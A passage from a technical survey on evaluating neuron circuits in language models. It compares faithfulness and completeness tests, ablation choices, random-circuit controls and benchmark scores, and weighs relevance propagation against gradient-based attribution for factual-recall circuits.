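Errors can also cancel when scores are averaged across prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. On average the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour fairly well, but scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

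Such extreme scores can arise when the full model scores the right answer only slightly above the wrong one, because the denominator is then tiny. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5, and the baseline is zero. Averaging the differences across prompts before dividing gives a faithfulness of 1. Dividing for each prompt first gives 0.9 and 5, which average to 2.95. Arora and colleagues average before dividing, which is more stable but hides the variation between prompts.

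### Sufficiency and necessity

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. A circuit can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the answer depends on at most two neurons, A and B, and the proposed circuit contains only A:

| How the answer depends on the neurons | Faithfulness of A | Completeness of A |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 |
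| Either A or B is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Both A and B are needed | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B still gives the answer when A is gone. In the third, A is necessary but not sufficient. Ablating A destroys the behaviour, but A alone doesn't give the answer, so the ablation result by itself can overstate A's role.

Real circuits often pass faithfulness tests only in part. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only eight neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. They found 11 neurons that mostly explain why the model continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". The full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only the 11 neurons active, the probability was still about 0.93, and with only those 11 zeroed, it fell to about 0.20. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient,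 but other neurons can still lead the model to produce "eat" fairly often without it.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied stricter tests to four published circuits of attention heads and MLP layers in trained models. Their strictest necessity test requires the model's performance without the circuit to be statistically unrelated to its normal performance. Only one circuit, from a toy model, passed. None passed the strictest sufficiency test, which requires the circuit and the full model each to outperform the other about half the time.

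Shi and colleagues also found that removing a circuit can do more damage than removing the entire model. This happened for two circuits when they replaced activations with values from another prompt, possibly because removing only the circuit leaves in place the parts of the model that suppress the correct answer. In the Dallas example, the logit difference might then fall to −0.2, below the baseline of 0.5, for a completeness of −0.2. They conclude that this kind of test isn't enough to judge a circuit.

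### What should replace an ablated activation?

Both scores depend on the value that replaces an ablated activation. The usual choices are zero, an average, and the neuron's value on a second prompt (counterfactual ablation). The table shows what each would do to two invented neurons on the Dallas question. The average over capital questions assumes that only one of the fifty is about Texas.

| Replacement | Texas neuron | Capital neuron |
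|---|---|---|
| None (normal activation) | 4 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average over fifty capital questions | 0.08 | 3 |
| Average over ordinary text | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Value on the Chicago question | 0 | 3 |

All four replacements remove the information about Texas, but only zero and the average over ordinary text remove the capital neuron's contribution. With the other two, a circuit can leave out that neuron and still have perfect faithfulness.

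Miller and colleagues illustrate how the type of ablation affects which connections belong in a circuit. They use a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because its weights were compiled from a short program. The transformer calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but counterfactual ablation leaves it intact, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods that used counterfactual ablation seemed to make mistakes when the researchers graded them against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three scored perfectly against the counterfactual-ablation circuit.

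There may be no single correct circuit for "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", because the best ablation method depends on what we want to explain. Zero ablation is more suitable for explaining how the model comes to name a capital at all, while counterfactual ablation is better for explaining why, given that it names one, it says "Austin" rather than "Springfield".

Replacing ablated activations with their average over ordinary text is a reasonable compromise. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, where they trained models with almost all weights set to zero. One circuit, for closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating everything outside their circuits preserved performance, while ablating the circuits themselves severely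 harmed it. A circuit can therefore pass both tests, at least for simple tasks in models trained to have small circuits.

### Ablation can create states the model never reaches

Setting a neuron to zero can disrupt later layers simply because the value is unusual, but the neuron's average activation can be unrealistic too. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 on a tenth of prompts and zero on the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes. Setting hundreds of thousands of neurons to their averages at once produces a combination of activations that no real prompt would.

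Counterfactual ablation avoids the first problem because it gives each component a value that it would actually have on some input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer it partly for this reason in *MIB*, the paper on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. But the combination of values can still be unnatural. If half the neurons have their Dallas values and half have their Chicago values, a later layer may receive evidence for both Texas and Illinois, which neither question would normally produce.

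In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether altering a model's signals during a faithfulness test distorts the score. They selected 100 pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers. Then they restored the normal signals at some of the altered places. In 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 tested with activations from other prompts, at least one restoration gave the higher score to the circuit that better reproduced the answers.

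Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and some attempts restored 80% of the eligible groups of connections, so the figure of 96 is weaker evidence than it seems. It is more convincing that restoring about 5% of the groups was enough in 60 pairs, and that the result held on new prompts. A circuit's score can therefore depend heavily on a few inputs from outside it.

### The choice can reverse a ranking

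The original researchers reported that the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable procedures and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. They varied whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and whether they treated token positions separately. Even using more prompts to calculate the averages raised the score.

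Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing only the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Their software therefore reports several tests instead of a single score.

Geng and colleagues measured how often the worse of two equal-sized circuits scores as more faithful. One of their tasks was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 4.4% of pairs. When they set those activations to zero instead (zero ablation), this rose to 53.4%, and the worse circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate in those cases.

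This comparison is somewhat unfair to zero ablation, because Geng and colleagues decided which circuit was better by running both with activations from other prompts. Zero ablation may partly measure something different, as in the example with the compiled transformer. But faithfulness scores were also sometimes wrong when both tests used the same kind of ablation. Among circuits found automatically in ordinary language models, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss from choosing the worse circuit was at most about two percentage points. So faithfulness can usually separate a good circuit from a bad one, but small differences in the score don't mean much.

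Researchers must also choose whether to test a circuit's nodes or its connections. A test that keeps every outgoing connection of each chosen component gives the circuit many routes that the researchers never listed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on a copying task. A good score for a list of neurons is therefore not evidence that a diagram of their connections is right.

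### Random circuits as a control

A faithfulness of 0.6 is meaningless if a random circuit of the same size scores equally well. The effect of ablating the circuit should also be compared with that of ablating a random one, since almost any large enough deletion will harm a model. Li and Subramani therefore compared their neuron circuits with equal numbers of random neurons.

Comparing a circuit with random ones can make a result much more convincing. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) studied circuits for rating the usefulness of data samples. Setting a circuit to zero reduced the correlation between the new and original ratings to below 0.1, while doing the same to random sets of connections left it above 0.89. Seth and colleagues' software reports how many standard deviations a circuit scores above the average random one, which also accounts for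 how much random circuits vary.

Shi and colleagues compared four published circuits with random circuits of several sizes. Two were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. All four are clearly better than chance, even though they failed most of the strict tests.

The necessity results depended on where the random connections came from. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equal number of random connections from outside it. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself, the difference was no longer significant for one of the four circuits.

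For neurons, a random set of the same size is a weak control. If we picked 257 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B at random, there would be about a 13% chance of including any of the 257 in the Dallas circuit. Many of the random neurons would also be nearly inactive on the question, so ablating them would change little. A harder test would use random neurons from the same layers with similar activations, to show whether the relevance scores add anything to picking active neurons.

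### Averaging over circuit sizes

To avoid judging methods at a single circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1:

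CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here k is the circuit's share of the connections, from 0 to 1, and f(k) is its faithfulness. A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. For example, suppose we measure two methods at only three sizes and join the points with straight lines:

| Method | Faithfulness at 0%, 50% and 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1.2, 1 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

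Method A has the better CPR because faithfulness above 1 raises that score. Method B has the better CMD because its half-sized circuit matches the model exactly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding parts that help a model do a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including behaviour we may not want. CMD is therefore the better measure for explaining a factual answer.

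*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for finding suppressing components. A method that ranks components by absolute score includes strong suppressors in even its smallest circuits, which lowers their faithfulness and raises CMD. This objection is fair for small circuits, but a circuit with the right balance of supporting and suppressing components should still have a faithfulness close to 1, which lowers CMD.

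A bigger problem for neuron circuits is that both measures give very little weight to small circuits. Seven of the ten sizes are 10% or less, but together they cover only a tenth of the range. Half of the score comes from sizes between 50% and 100%. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 at every size below 1%, and 1 from there on, would have a CMD of less than 0.01. On this benchmark, that is as good as the best published results, while random circuits in language models score between 0.68 and 0.75. The Dallas circuit contains about 0.06% of the model's neurons. The benchmark counts connections rather than neurons, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a good CMD is little evidence that circuits that small are faithful. For those, it is better to look at the faithfulness curve itself.

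### When several routes lead to the same fact

Circuits for facts are especially hard to test by ablation because a model may have several ways to retrieve the same fact. In the running example, suppose another set of neurons can supply "Austin" when the circuit is ablated, leaving a logit difference of 3.3 instead of 0.85. Faithfulness is still 0.9, but completeness rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The circuit then seems almost unnecessary, although the model may normally use it.

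The best evidence that this happens with facts comes from Hochman and colleagues, who found a second working set of layers for most facts in both of their models. They tested each model on 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (German). For each prompt, they first looked for the earliest layer after which processing the name further is unnecessary, by copying the name's representation from one layer into all the later ones and checking whether the model still answered correctly. On average, that layer was about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B.

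The first set of layers the researchers found for each fact ended by that point. When they let the search continue into deeper layers, the alternative sets in Llama had about 9.5 layers on average, compared with about six for the first set, and ended around layer 14. For 35.4% of the Llama prompts, they could join the beginning of one set to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

The search was greedy. It skipped as many layers as it could at each step and never went back, so it probably missed other routes. Where the alternatives lie also depends partly on the ablation. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers the latest representation from the route itself, instead of activations from another person's prompt, the alternatives in Llama finished around layer 18, though their length barely changed. The experiment tested whole layers, so it doesn't show how many neurons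 share each job.

Redundant routes may be active all the time or only after damage. The second case is called self-repair, and Hochman and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found it. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated the main components, others compensated, an outcome they called the "hydra effect". Wang and colleagues found "backup heads" in GPT-2 that took over from certain attention heads only when those heads were disrupted.

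If a model still gives the right answer after its circuit is ablated, a completeness score can't show whether backup neurons changed in response to the damage or another route was contributing from the start. Researchers could test this by ablating the circuit while holding the suspected backup neurons at their original activations. If the answer now disappears, the backup depended on those neurons changing. If it survives, another route was probably contributing all along, so the circuit is incomplete.

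A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can produce the answer, but not that it normally does. If a model has redundant routes to an answer, researchers could ablate everything except a rarely used backup, and the model might still answer correctly. This is one reason to choose neurons by their relevance in an unmodified run instead of searching for any set that passes the ablation test.

### Testing what the neurons represent

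None of the tests so far checks whether the labels correctly describe what the neurons do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is much stricter. The researcher states what information each part of the circuit carries, then replaces that part's activation with its activation on another prompt where that information is the same. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour shouldn't change.

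For the Dallas question, suppose we claim that certain neurons represent Texas and nothing more specific. If that is right, we could replace their activations with those from the same question about Houston, and the model should still answer "Austin". If the neurons represent Dallas, the replacement would supply the wrong information and might change the answer. In the same test, we can replace the activations of parts we claim are irrelevant with those from any prompt.

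A full test makes these replacements separately along every path from the input to the output, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. Information can pass through or skip each of the 64 blocks, which gives 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) paths, even before we separate heads and neurons. Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their experiments because such tests are so often impractical.

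Another test, which takes less work, is to change the information and predict the new answer. Mueller and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. If some part of a model records whether to carry a one, then copying its activation from 30 + 47, which needs no carrying, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Similarly, copying the Texas neurons' activations from the Chicago question should make the model answer "Springfield". The score is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted answer.

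Mean ablation is weaker evidence than either of these tests because it doesn't test any prediction about what the neurons in the circuit represent. It checks only whether the model's output depends on the question-specific activations of the neurons outside the circuit. The faithfulness score would be the same whether the neurons labelled "Texas" represented Texas, Dallas or large American cities in general.

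## Is relevance propagation more accurate than gradient-based attribution?

One attribution method can be more accurate than another in two ways. Its scores can be closer to the effects that activation patching would measure, or its highest-scoring neurons can form a more faithful circuit. Zhang and colleagues warn that closer scores don't guarantee a more faithful circuit, because a faithfulness test changes many parts of the model at once. Researchers have mostly compared relevance patching (RelP) with ordinary gradients on closeness to activation patching, and with integrated gradients (IG) on circuit faithfulness.

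### Why ordinary gradients go wrong

Attribution patching (AtP), the simplest gradient method, differs from paired RelP only in using the ordinary gradient instead of a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimated that AtP could score every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster than activation patching. Nanda recommended AtP for generating hypotheses to test later. For this use, missing an important neuron is worse than overrating an unimportant one.

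Saturation can make AtP miss important neurons. Suppose the logit difference between "Austin" and "Springfield" rises one for one with a Texas neuron's activation up to 3, and is flat above that. The activation is 4 on the Dallas question and 0 on the Chicago question, so patching in the Chicago activation lowers the difference by 3. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so AtP predicts no change.

Normalisation can cause an even larger error. Suppose a residual stream has only two coordinates, and the logit difference is ten times the first coordinate divided by the stream's length. If the stream is (10, 0) on the Dallas question and (0, 10) on the Chicago question, patching the whole stream lowers the difference from 10 to 0. But at (10, 0), slightly increasing the first coordinate has no effect because the length grows in proportion, and slightly changing the second has almost no effect. The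 gradient is therefore zero, so AtP again predicts no change.

RelP gets this example right. It freezes the length at 10, so the logit difference equals the first coordinate, and it predicts a fall of 10. The prediction is correct because the two streams have the same length. If the patch changed the stream to (10, 10) instead, the difference would fall by about 2.9, and both methods would predict no change.

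Small errors can also build up in a deep network. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive operations, and each slope is accurate only near the current activations. If each slope on a path through 30 nonlinear operations were 10% higher than the average slope over the actual change, the estimate for that path would be about 17 times the correct value. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so the result is often noisy rather than consistently too high. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite this noise as a main reason for replacing the gradient.

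All three problems get worse as the patched activation gets bigger. Nanda found that AtP worked decently for "small" activations, such as the output of one attention head, and badly for "big" ones, such as the whole residual stream. A single neuron is a small part of the stream, so AtP should work fairly well for neurons.

### Integrated gradients

IG deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at several points between a baseline and the actual activation:

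IG score = (actual activation − baseline activation) × average gradient between them

In the saturation example, the baseline is the Chicago activation, 0. With five evenly spaced points, the gradient is 1 at 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, and 0 at 3.2 and 4. The average gradient is 0.6, so the score is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. With ten points the score is 2.8, and it approaches the true effect of 3 as the number of points grows. But each extra point takes another backward pass.

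IG was designed for a network's inputs, but Arora and colleagues describe three ways to apply it to internal neurons. Conductance moves the input gradually from the baseline to the actual prompt, and at each step multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation. IG-inputs also moves the input, but multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the neuron's activation. IG-activations keeps the prompt fixed and varies the neuron's activation directly.

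Conductance and IG-inputs can give different scores. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while its gradient is 2 after the first step and 0 after the second. Conductance multiplies the gradient by the change in activation at each step and adds the results, which gives 2 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 8. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient of 1 by the total change of 4, which gives 4. The two agree closely if the neuron's activation changes at a steady rate. Arora and colleagues regard conductance as the most principled version and IG-inputs as a misspecified form of it, but recent benchmarks use IG-inputs and IG-activations.

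IG's accuracy also depends on whether it moves one part of the model at a time or many together. Moving one part alone, with enough points, gives exactly the effect that activation patching measures, so Zhang and Wang treat this version as the upper limit on accuracy. But for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which they estimate at about 25 GPU-days for one task. Treating the model's 458,752 neurons the same way would take about 4.6 million passes, even without separating token positions. Arora and colleagues needed just ten passes, which is possible only if many neurons move together.

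Moving neurons together can produce better circuits, although it doesn't measure each neuron's individual effect. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 3, and the logit difference is A + B, up to a maximum of 3. Patching either neuron to 0 changes nothing, because the other keeps the logit difference at 3. A perfect estimate of the individual effects therefore gives both neurons a score of 0, and a circuit built from those scores omits both. If IG moves both neurons up from 0 together, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so each neuron gets a score of 1.5. These scores overestimate the individual effects, but they put both neurons in the circuit.

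### Where the two methods agree

In a linear network, RelP and IG give identical scores. The gradient is the same at every point, so IG's averaging has no effect, and RelP has no nonlinear operations to replace. Any difference in accuracy must come from how they handle nonlinear operations.

RelP and IG also agree on some nonlinear operations when each is taken separately with a baseline of zero. For SiLU, IG uses the average slope between 0 and z, which is SiLU(z)/z = σ(z). RelP freezes this same multiplier. For the product in a gated MLP block with that multiplier frozen, the gradient at a fraction α of the input is α times the gradient at the full input. The average of α between 0 and 1 is one half, so IG halves the gradient, as the half rule does.

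In these operations, RelP uses a formula to compute what IG approximates by sampling points. The two methods differ on normalisation and attention, where the divisor and the attention weights vary along IG's path but RelP fixes them at their final values.

The implicit baseline of zero can be a disadvantage when the second prompt's activation is not zero. The next table compares the methods on the earlier saturating curve, with the curve treated as RelP treats SiLU. RelP's multiplier at an activation of 4 is 3/4, or 0.75.

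| Method | Predicted fall, activation 4 to 0 | Predicted fall, activation 4 to 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | 0 | 0 |
| IG, ten points | 2.8 | 0 |
| RelP | 3 | 0.375 |
| True effect | 3 | 0 |

RelP is the only method that estimates the large change exactly, but it also is the only one that gets the small change wrong, so it is more of a compromise than a strict improvement on the gradient. The compromise is usually good for a search, because overlooking the first neuron would be a more serious mistake than slightly overrating the second.

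### Knowledge neurons, an earlier use of IG for facts

In 2022, Dai and colleagues used IG to look for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) explains that they gave the model prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and used the probability of the correct answer, "France", as the output quantity. They raised one neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps, averaged the gradients and multiplied the average by the normal value. This is IG-activations with a baseline of zero. They counted neurons that scored above a chosen threshold as knowledge neurons for that fact.

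Chen and colleagues adapted the method to Llama 2 7B and tested whether the neurons chosen for a question were specific to it. They rewrote the questions as multiple choice, with a letter as the answer, then boosted or suppressed the neurons chosen for each question. They divided the average change in the correct answer's probability by the change on unrelated questions, so a ratio of 1 means the neurons affected related and unrelated questions equally.

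| Method | School subjects, boost | School subjects, suppress | Multilingual facts, boost | Multilingual facts, suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Adapted knowledge neurons | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, attribution scores only | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

On school subjects such as biology and physics, the adapted method did no better than picking neurons unrelated to the question. The full method did much better, mostly because it gives less weight to neurons that score highly on many questions and then removes the most common ones. Some of these promote option letters such as "A" and "B".

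This is weaker evidence against the original method, because the multiple-choice format probably caused part of the problem. A neuron that promotes the letter "B" will affect questions on any subject. But unpaired RelP scores also give credit to general neurons, such as L23/N8079, which helps the model name any state capital. A more accurate estimate of a neuron's effect doesn't show whether the neuron is specific to one fact.

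### Comparing estimates with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared AtP and RelP with activation patching on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts from three templates, swapping the subject and the indirect object in the second prompt of each pair. The output quantity was the difference between the logits of the two names.

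They scored each MLP block's output, each attention block's output and the residual stream, adding up the scores over each vector's coordinates. Then they calculated the correlation between each method's scores and the true patching effects. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise with the true effects in an exact straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP |
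|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

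RelP did better than AtP for MLP outputs in all eight models, often by a wide margin. It also did better for the residual stream in all eight, most clearly in Gemma 2 2B, where the correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.769. For attention outputs, the gains were small except in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2 7B, and AtP did slightly better in GPT-2 Small. The paper highlights the most extreme of the 24 comparisons, in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.006 for AtP and 0.956 for RelP.

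RelP did worst in the largest model, Qwen2 7B, where its scores had a correlation of 0.622 with the true effects of the MLP blocks and so accounted for only about 39% of the variance in those effects. This is a concern because Llama 3.1 8B, in which Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question, is about the same size. But one model isn't enough to show that RelP gets worse with scale, and RelP did well in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

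Correlation is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. A few badly misjudged blocks can lower it dramatically, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that AtP misjudges the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small. Because correlation ignores scale, a method whose estimates were all twice the true effects would still score 1.

The more important limitation is that the test scored whole blocks. Patching an MLP block changes thousands of neurons at once, and gradient-based estimates are poor for changes that large. Zhang and Wang also measured AtP's error for smaller parts of the model. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 45.4% for the residual stream and 35.2% for neurons read before their activation function. For neurons read after the activation function, the kind that neuron circuits use, it was only 4.3% in Pythia-410M and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B.

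A low median can hide large errors in a few important neurons. These models also lack the gated MLP blocks of Llama and Qwen. Still, AtP seems much better for individual neurons than its results on whole blocks suggest, which leaves less room for RelP to improve on it. The tests on whole blocks remain partly relevant, because ablating everything outside a circuit is also a large change. A direct comparison would require building neuron circuits with each method and testing them.

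### Comparing neuron circuits

Arora and colleagues did this for RelP and IG, using subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The sentences followed four templates, from simple ones such as "The parents" to ones with another noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested circuits of many sizes on 40 new pairs.

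With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. IG needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used only one. This is the most relevant result for neuron circuits because it comes from testing individual neurons in a fairly large model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found that RelP gave more faithful neuron circuits than IG for subject-verb agreement in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

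RelP's advantage didn't depend on having paired prompts. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the original sentences, giving both methods a baseline of zero, and RelP again needed fewer neurons. RelP also did better when they set the ablated neurons to zero instead of their average values.

RelP also chose better connections. Arora and colleagues compared it with IG-inputs using ten steps, and RelP's direct-effect scores gave the best circuits at every size. This result is harder to interpret because they describe stopping the gradients at intermediate MLP blocks only for RelP. Some of the improvement may come from measuring direct effects rather than from the propagation rules.

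It isn't clear why RelP should beat IG, since an exact version of IG would give the right effect for every neuron, and RelP can't improve on that as an estimate of individual effects. Ten points may be too few for IG to be accurate, and Arora and colleagues do cite the difficulty of computing IG accurately in deep models. Alternatively, RelP may divide credit among neurons in a way that suits a test of the whole circuit, as in the example with neurons A and B. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. This matters because the two methods often select different neurons, and using more points for IG would help only if the first explanation is right.

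The experiment also leaves out AtP, which uses the ordinary gradient. If that gradient is already accurate for individual neurons, AtP might have found equally good circuits with the same single backward pass. The results on whole heads and blocks suggest that IG with few steps is sometimes no better than the ordinary gradient at building circuits, so RelP's advantage over IG doesn't show that it would also beat AtP.

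### The benchmark result is a tie

Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which does include a form of AtP. Circuits in this benchmark consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies AtP to the connections between these parts, and EAP-IG does the same with integrated gradients. All the methods in the table use activations from a second prompt for ablation. Each score (CMD) is the distance from perfect faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower is better.

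| Task | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The table doesn't support the main text's claim that this experiment confirms RelP as the "best-performing attribution method" on the benchmark. RelP has the best score outright only on the hard science questions. It ties for first on two tasks and scores worse than EAP on the other two. Both methods average 0.08, and recalculating the averages from the rounded scores puts EAP very slightly ahead, at 0.080 to RelP's 0.084. The claim in the appendix is more careful, giving RelP the best score on three tasks and the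 second-best on two, although it doesn't mention the ties.

The comparison may also slightly favour RelP. Arora and colleagues substituted its propagation rules into both EAP and the input version of EAP-IG and reported whichever variant did best. They took the other methods' scores from the original benchmark paper.

Other choices affected CMD much more than the choice between RelP and EAP. When AtP scored the parts themselves instead of their connections, its average CMD was 0.45. When EAP used average activations for ablation instead of activations from another prompt, its CMD nearly doubled, from 0.08 to 0.15. On this benchmark, a researcher who already uses EAP would gain little by switching to RelP. This result may not apply to circuits of a few hundred neurons, because CMD gives very little weight to such small circuits, but it doesn't support using RelP for them either.

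### Newer corrections to attribution patching

In 2026, two groups of researchers with members in common proposed ways to correct AtP without using relevance propagation. Zhang and Wang add a term for the curvature of the output:

corrected score = gradient × change + ½ × second derivative × change²

For example, if the output is the square of an activation that falls from 3 to 1, the true change is −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so AtP predicts 6 × (−2) = −12. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4 and gives exactly −8. The correction takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass. For large changes, the method can split the patch into several smaller steps.

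This removed 72% to 90% of AtP's median error for attention heads, but only 2% to 7% for neurons read after the activation function. Zhang and Wang conclude that plain AtP is good enough for these neurons, which is more evidence that RelP has little left to correct.

They also found that adjusting for the curvature of a neuron's activation function made the estimates worse, because most of the relevant curvature comes later in the network. This isn't an argument against RelP, because although each of its rules covers a single operation, RelP applies them to every operation between the neuron and the output. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison, saying that it works on parts of a different size. That seems a missed opportunity, since Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had used it to score attention outputs.

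They did test GIM, another method that changes the backward pass. It adjusts how gradients pass through the softmax to find more faithful circuits. GIM's estimates for individual heads were significantly worse than AtP's on 12 of 13 tasks. A method designed to find good circuits can therefore still estimate individual effects badly, which is a reason to judge RelP by both standards.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang instead correct the AtP estimates by patching a small sample of neurons, which measures those neurons exactly. They then add the median error in the sample to the estimates for the neurons they haven't patched. For example, if the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09, they add 0.02 to every remaining estimate. The median is useful here because one extreme error barely affects it. They use the rest of their budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

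The method was tested on MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, using factual prompts. With 256 exact measurements per layer, the summed error was 1.2% of the summed true effects. The average error was 26% lower than when the same time was used to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The reduction was 12% in Qwen3 14B and 17.5% in Qwen3 32B. In Gemma, the method took 1.3 seconds per layer, or about 55 seconds for all 42 layers, which is much slower than RelP but far faster than patching every neuron.

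The same idea should work with RelP, since one can measure and correct the errors of any estimate. Nobody seems to have tried this. Doing so would also show directly whether RelP has smaller errors than AtP on individual neurons before correction.

### Do these results apply to factual questions?

The tests of RelP's accuracy on individual neurons all used subject-verb agreement rather than factual recall. That task requires grammar, and the prompt contains the relevant noun. The benchmark's science questions require knowledge, but that test scored attention heads and whole blocks, not individual neurons.

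The accuracy of gradient-based attribution probably depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many neurons per layer of Gemma 2 9B they would have to patch, starting with the largest AtP estimates, to reduce the total error to 1%. They would have to patch 32 for subject-verb agreement, where the gradient estimates were already close to the target, but 5,664 of the layer's 14,336 neurons for factual prompts.

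Zhang and Wang found a similar difference for attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. On the indirect-object task, their multi-step correction cut the error for the five most important heads from 19.8% to 3.5% of the range of true effects. On factual prompts, the error fell only from 53.2% to 48.7%. They created the second factual prompt by replacing one token with a random one, which may produce stranger activations than a change from "Dallas" to "Chicago". Even so, a method that works on names or grammar may not work equally well on facts.

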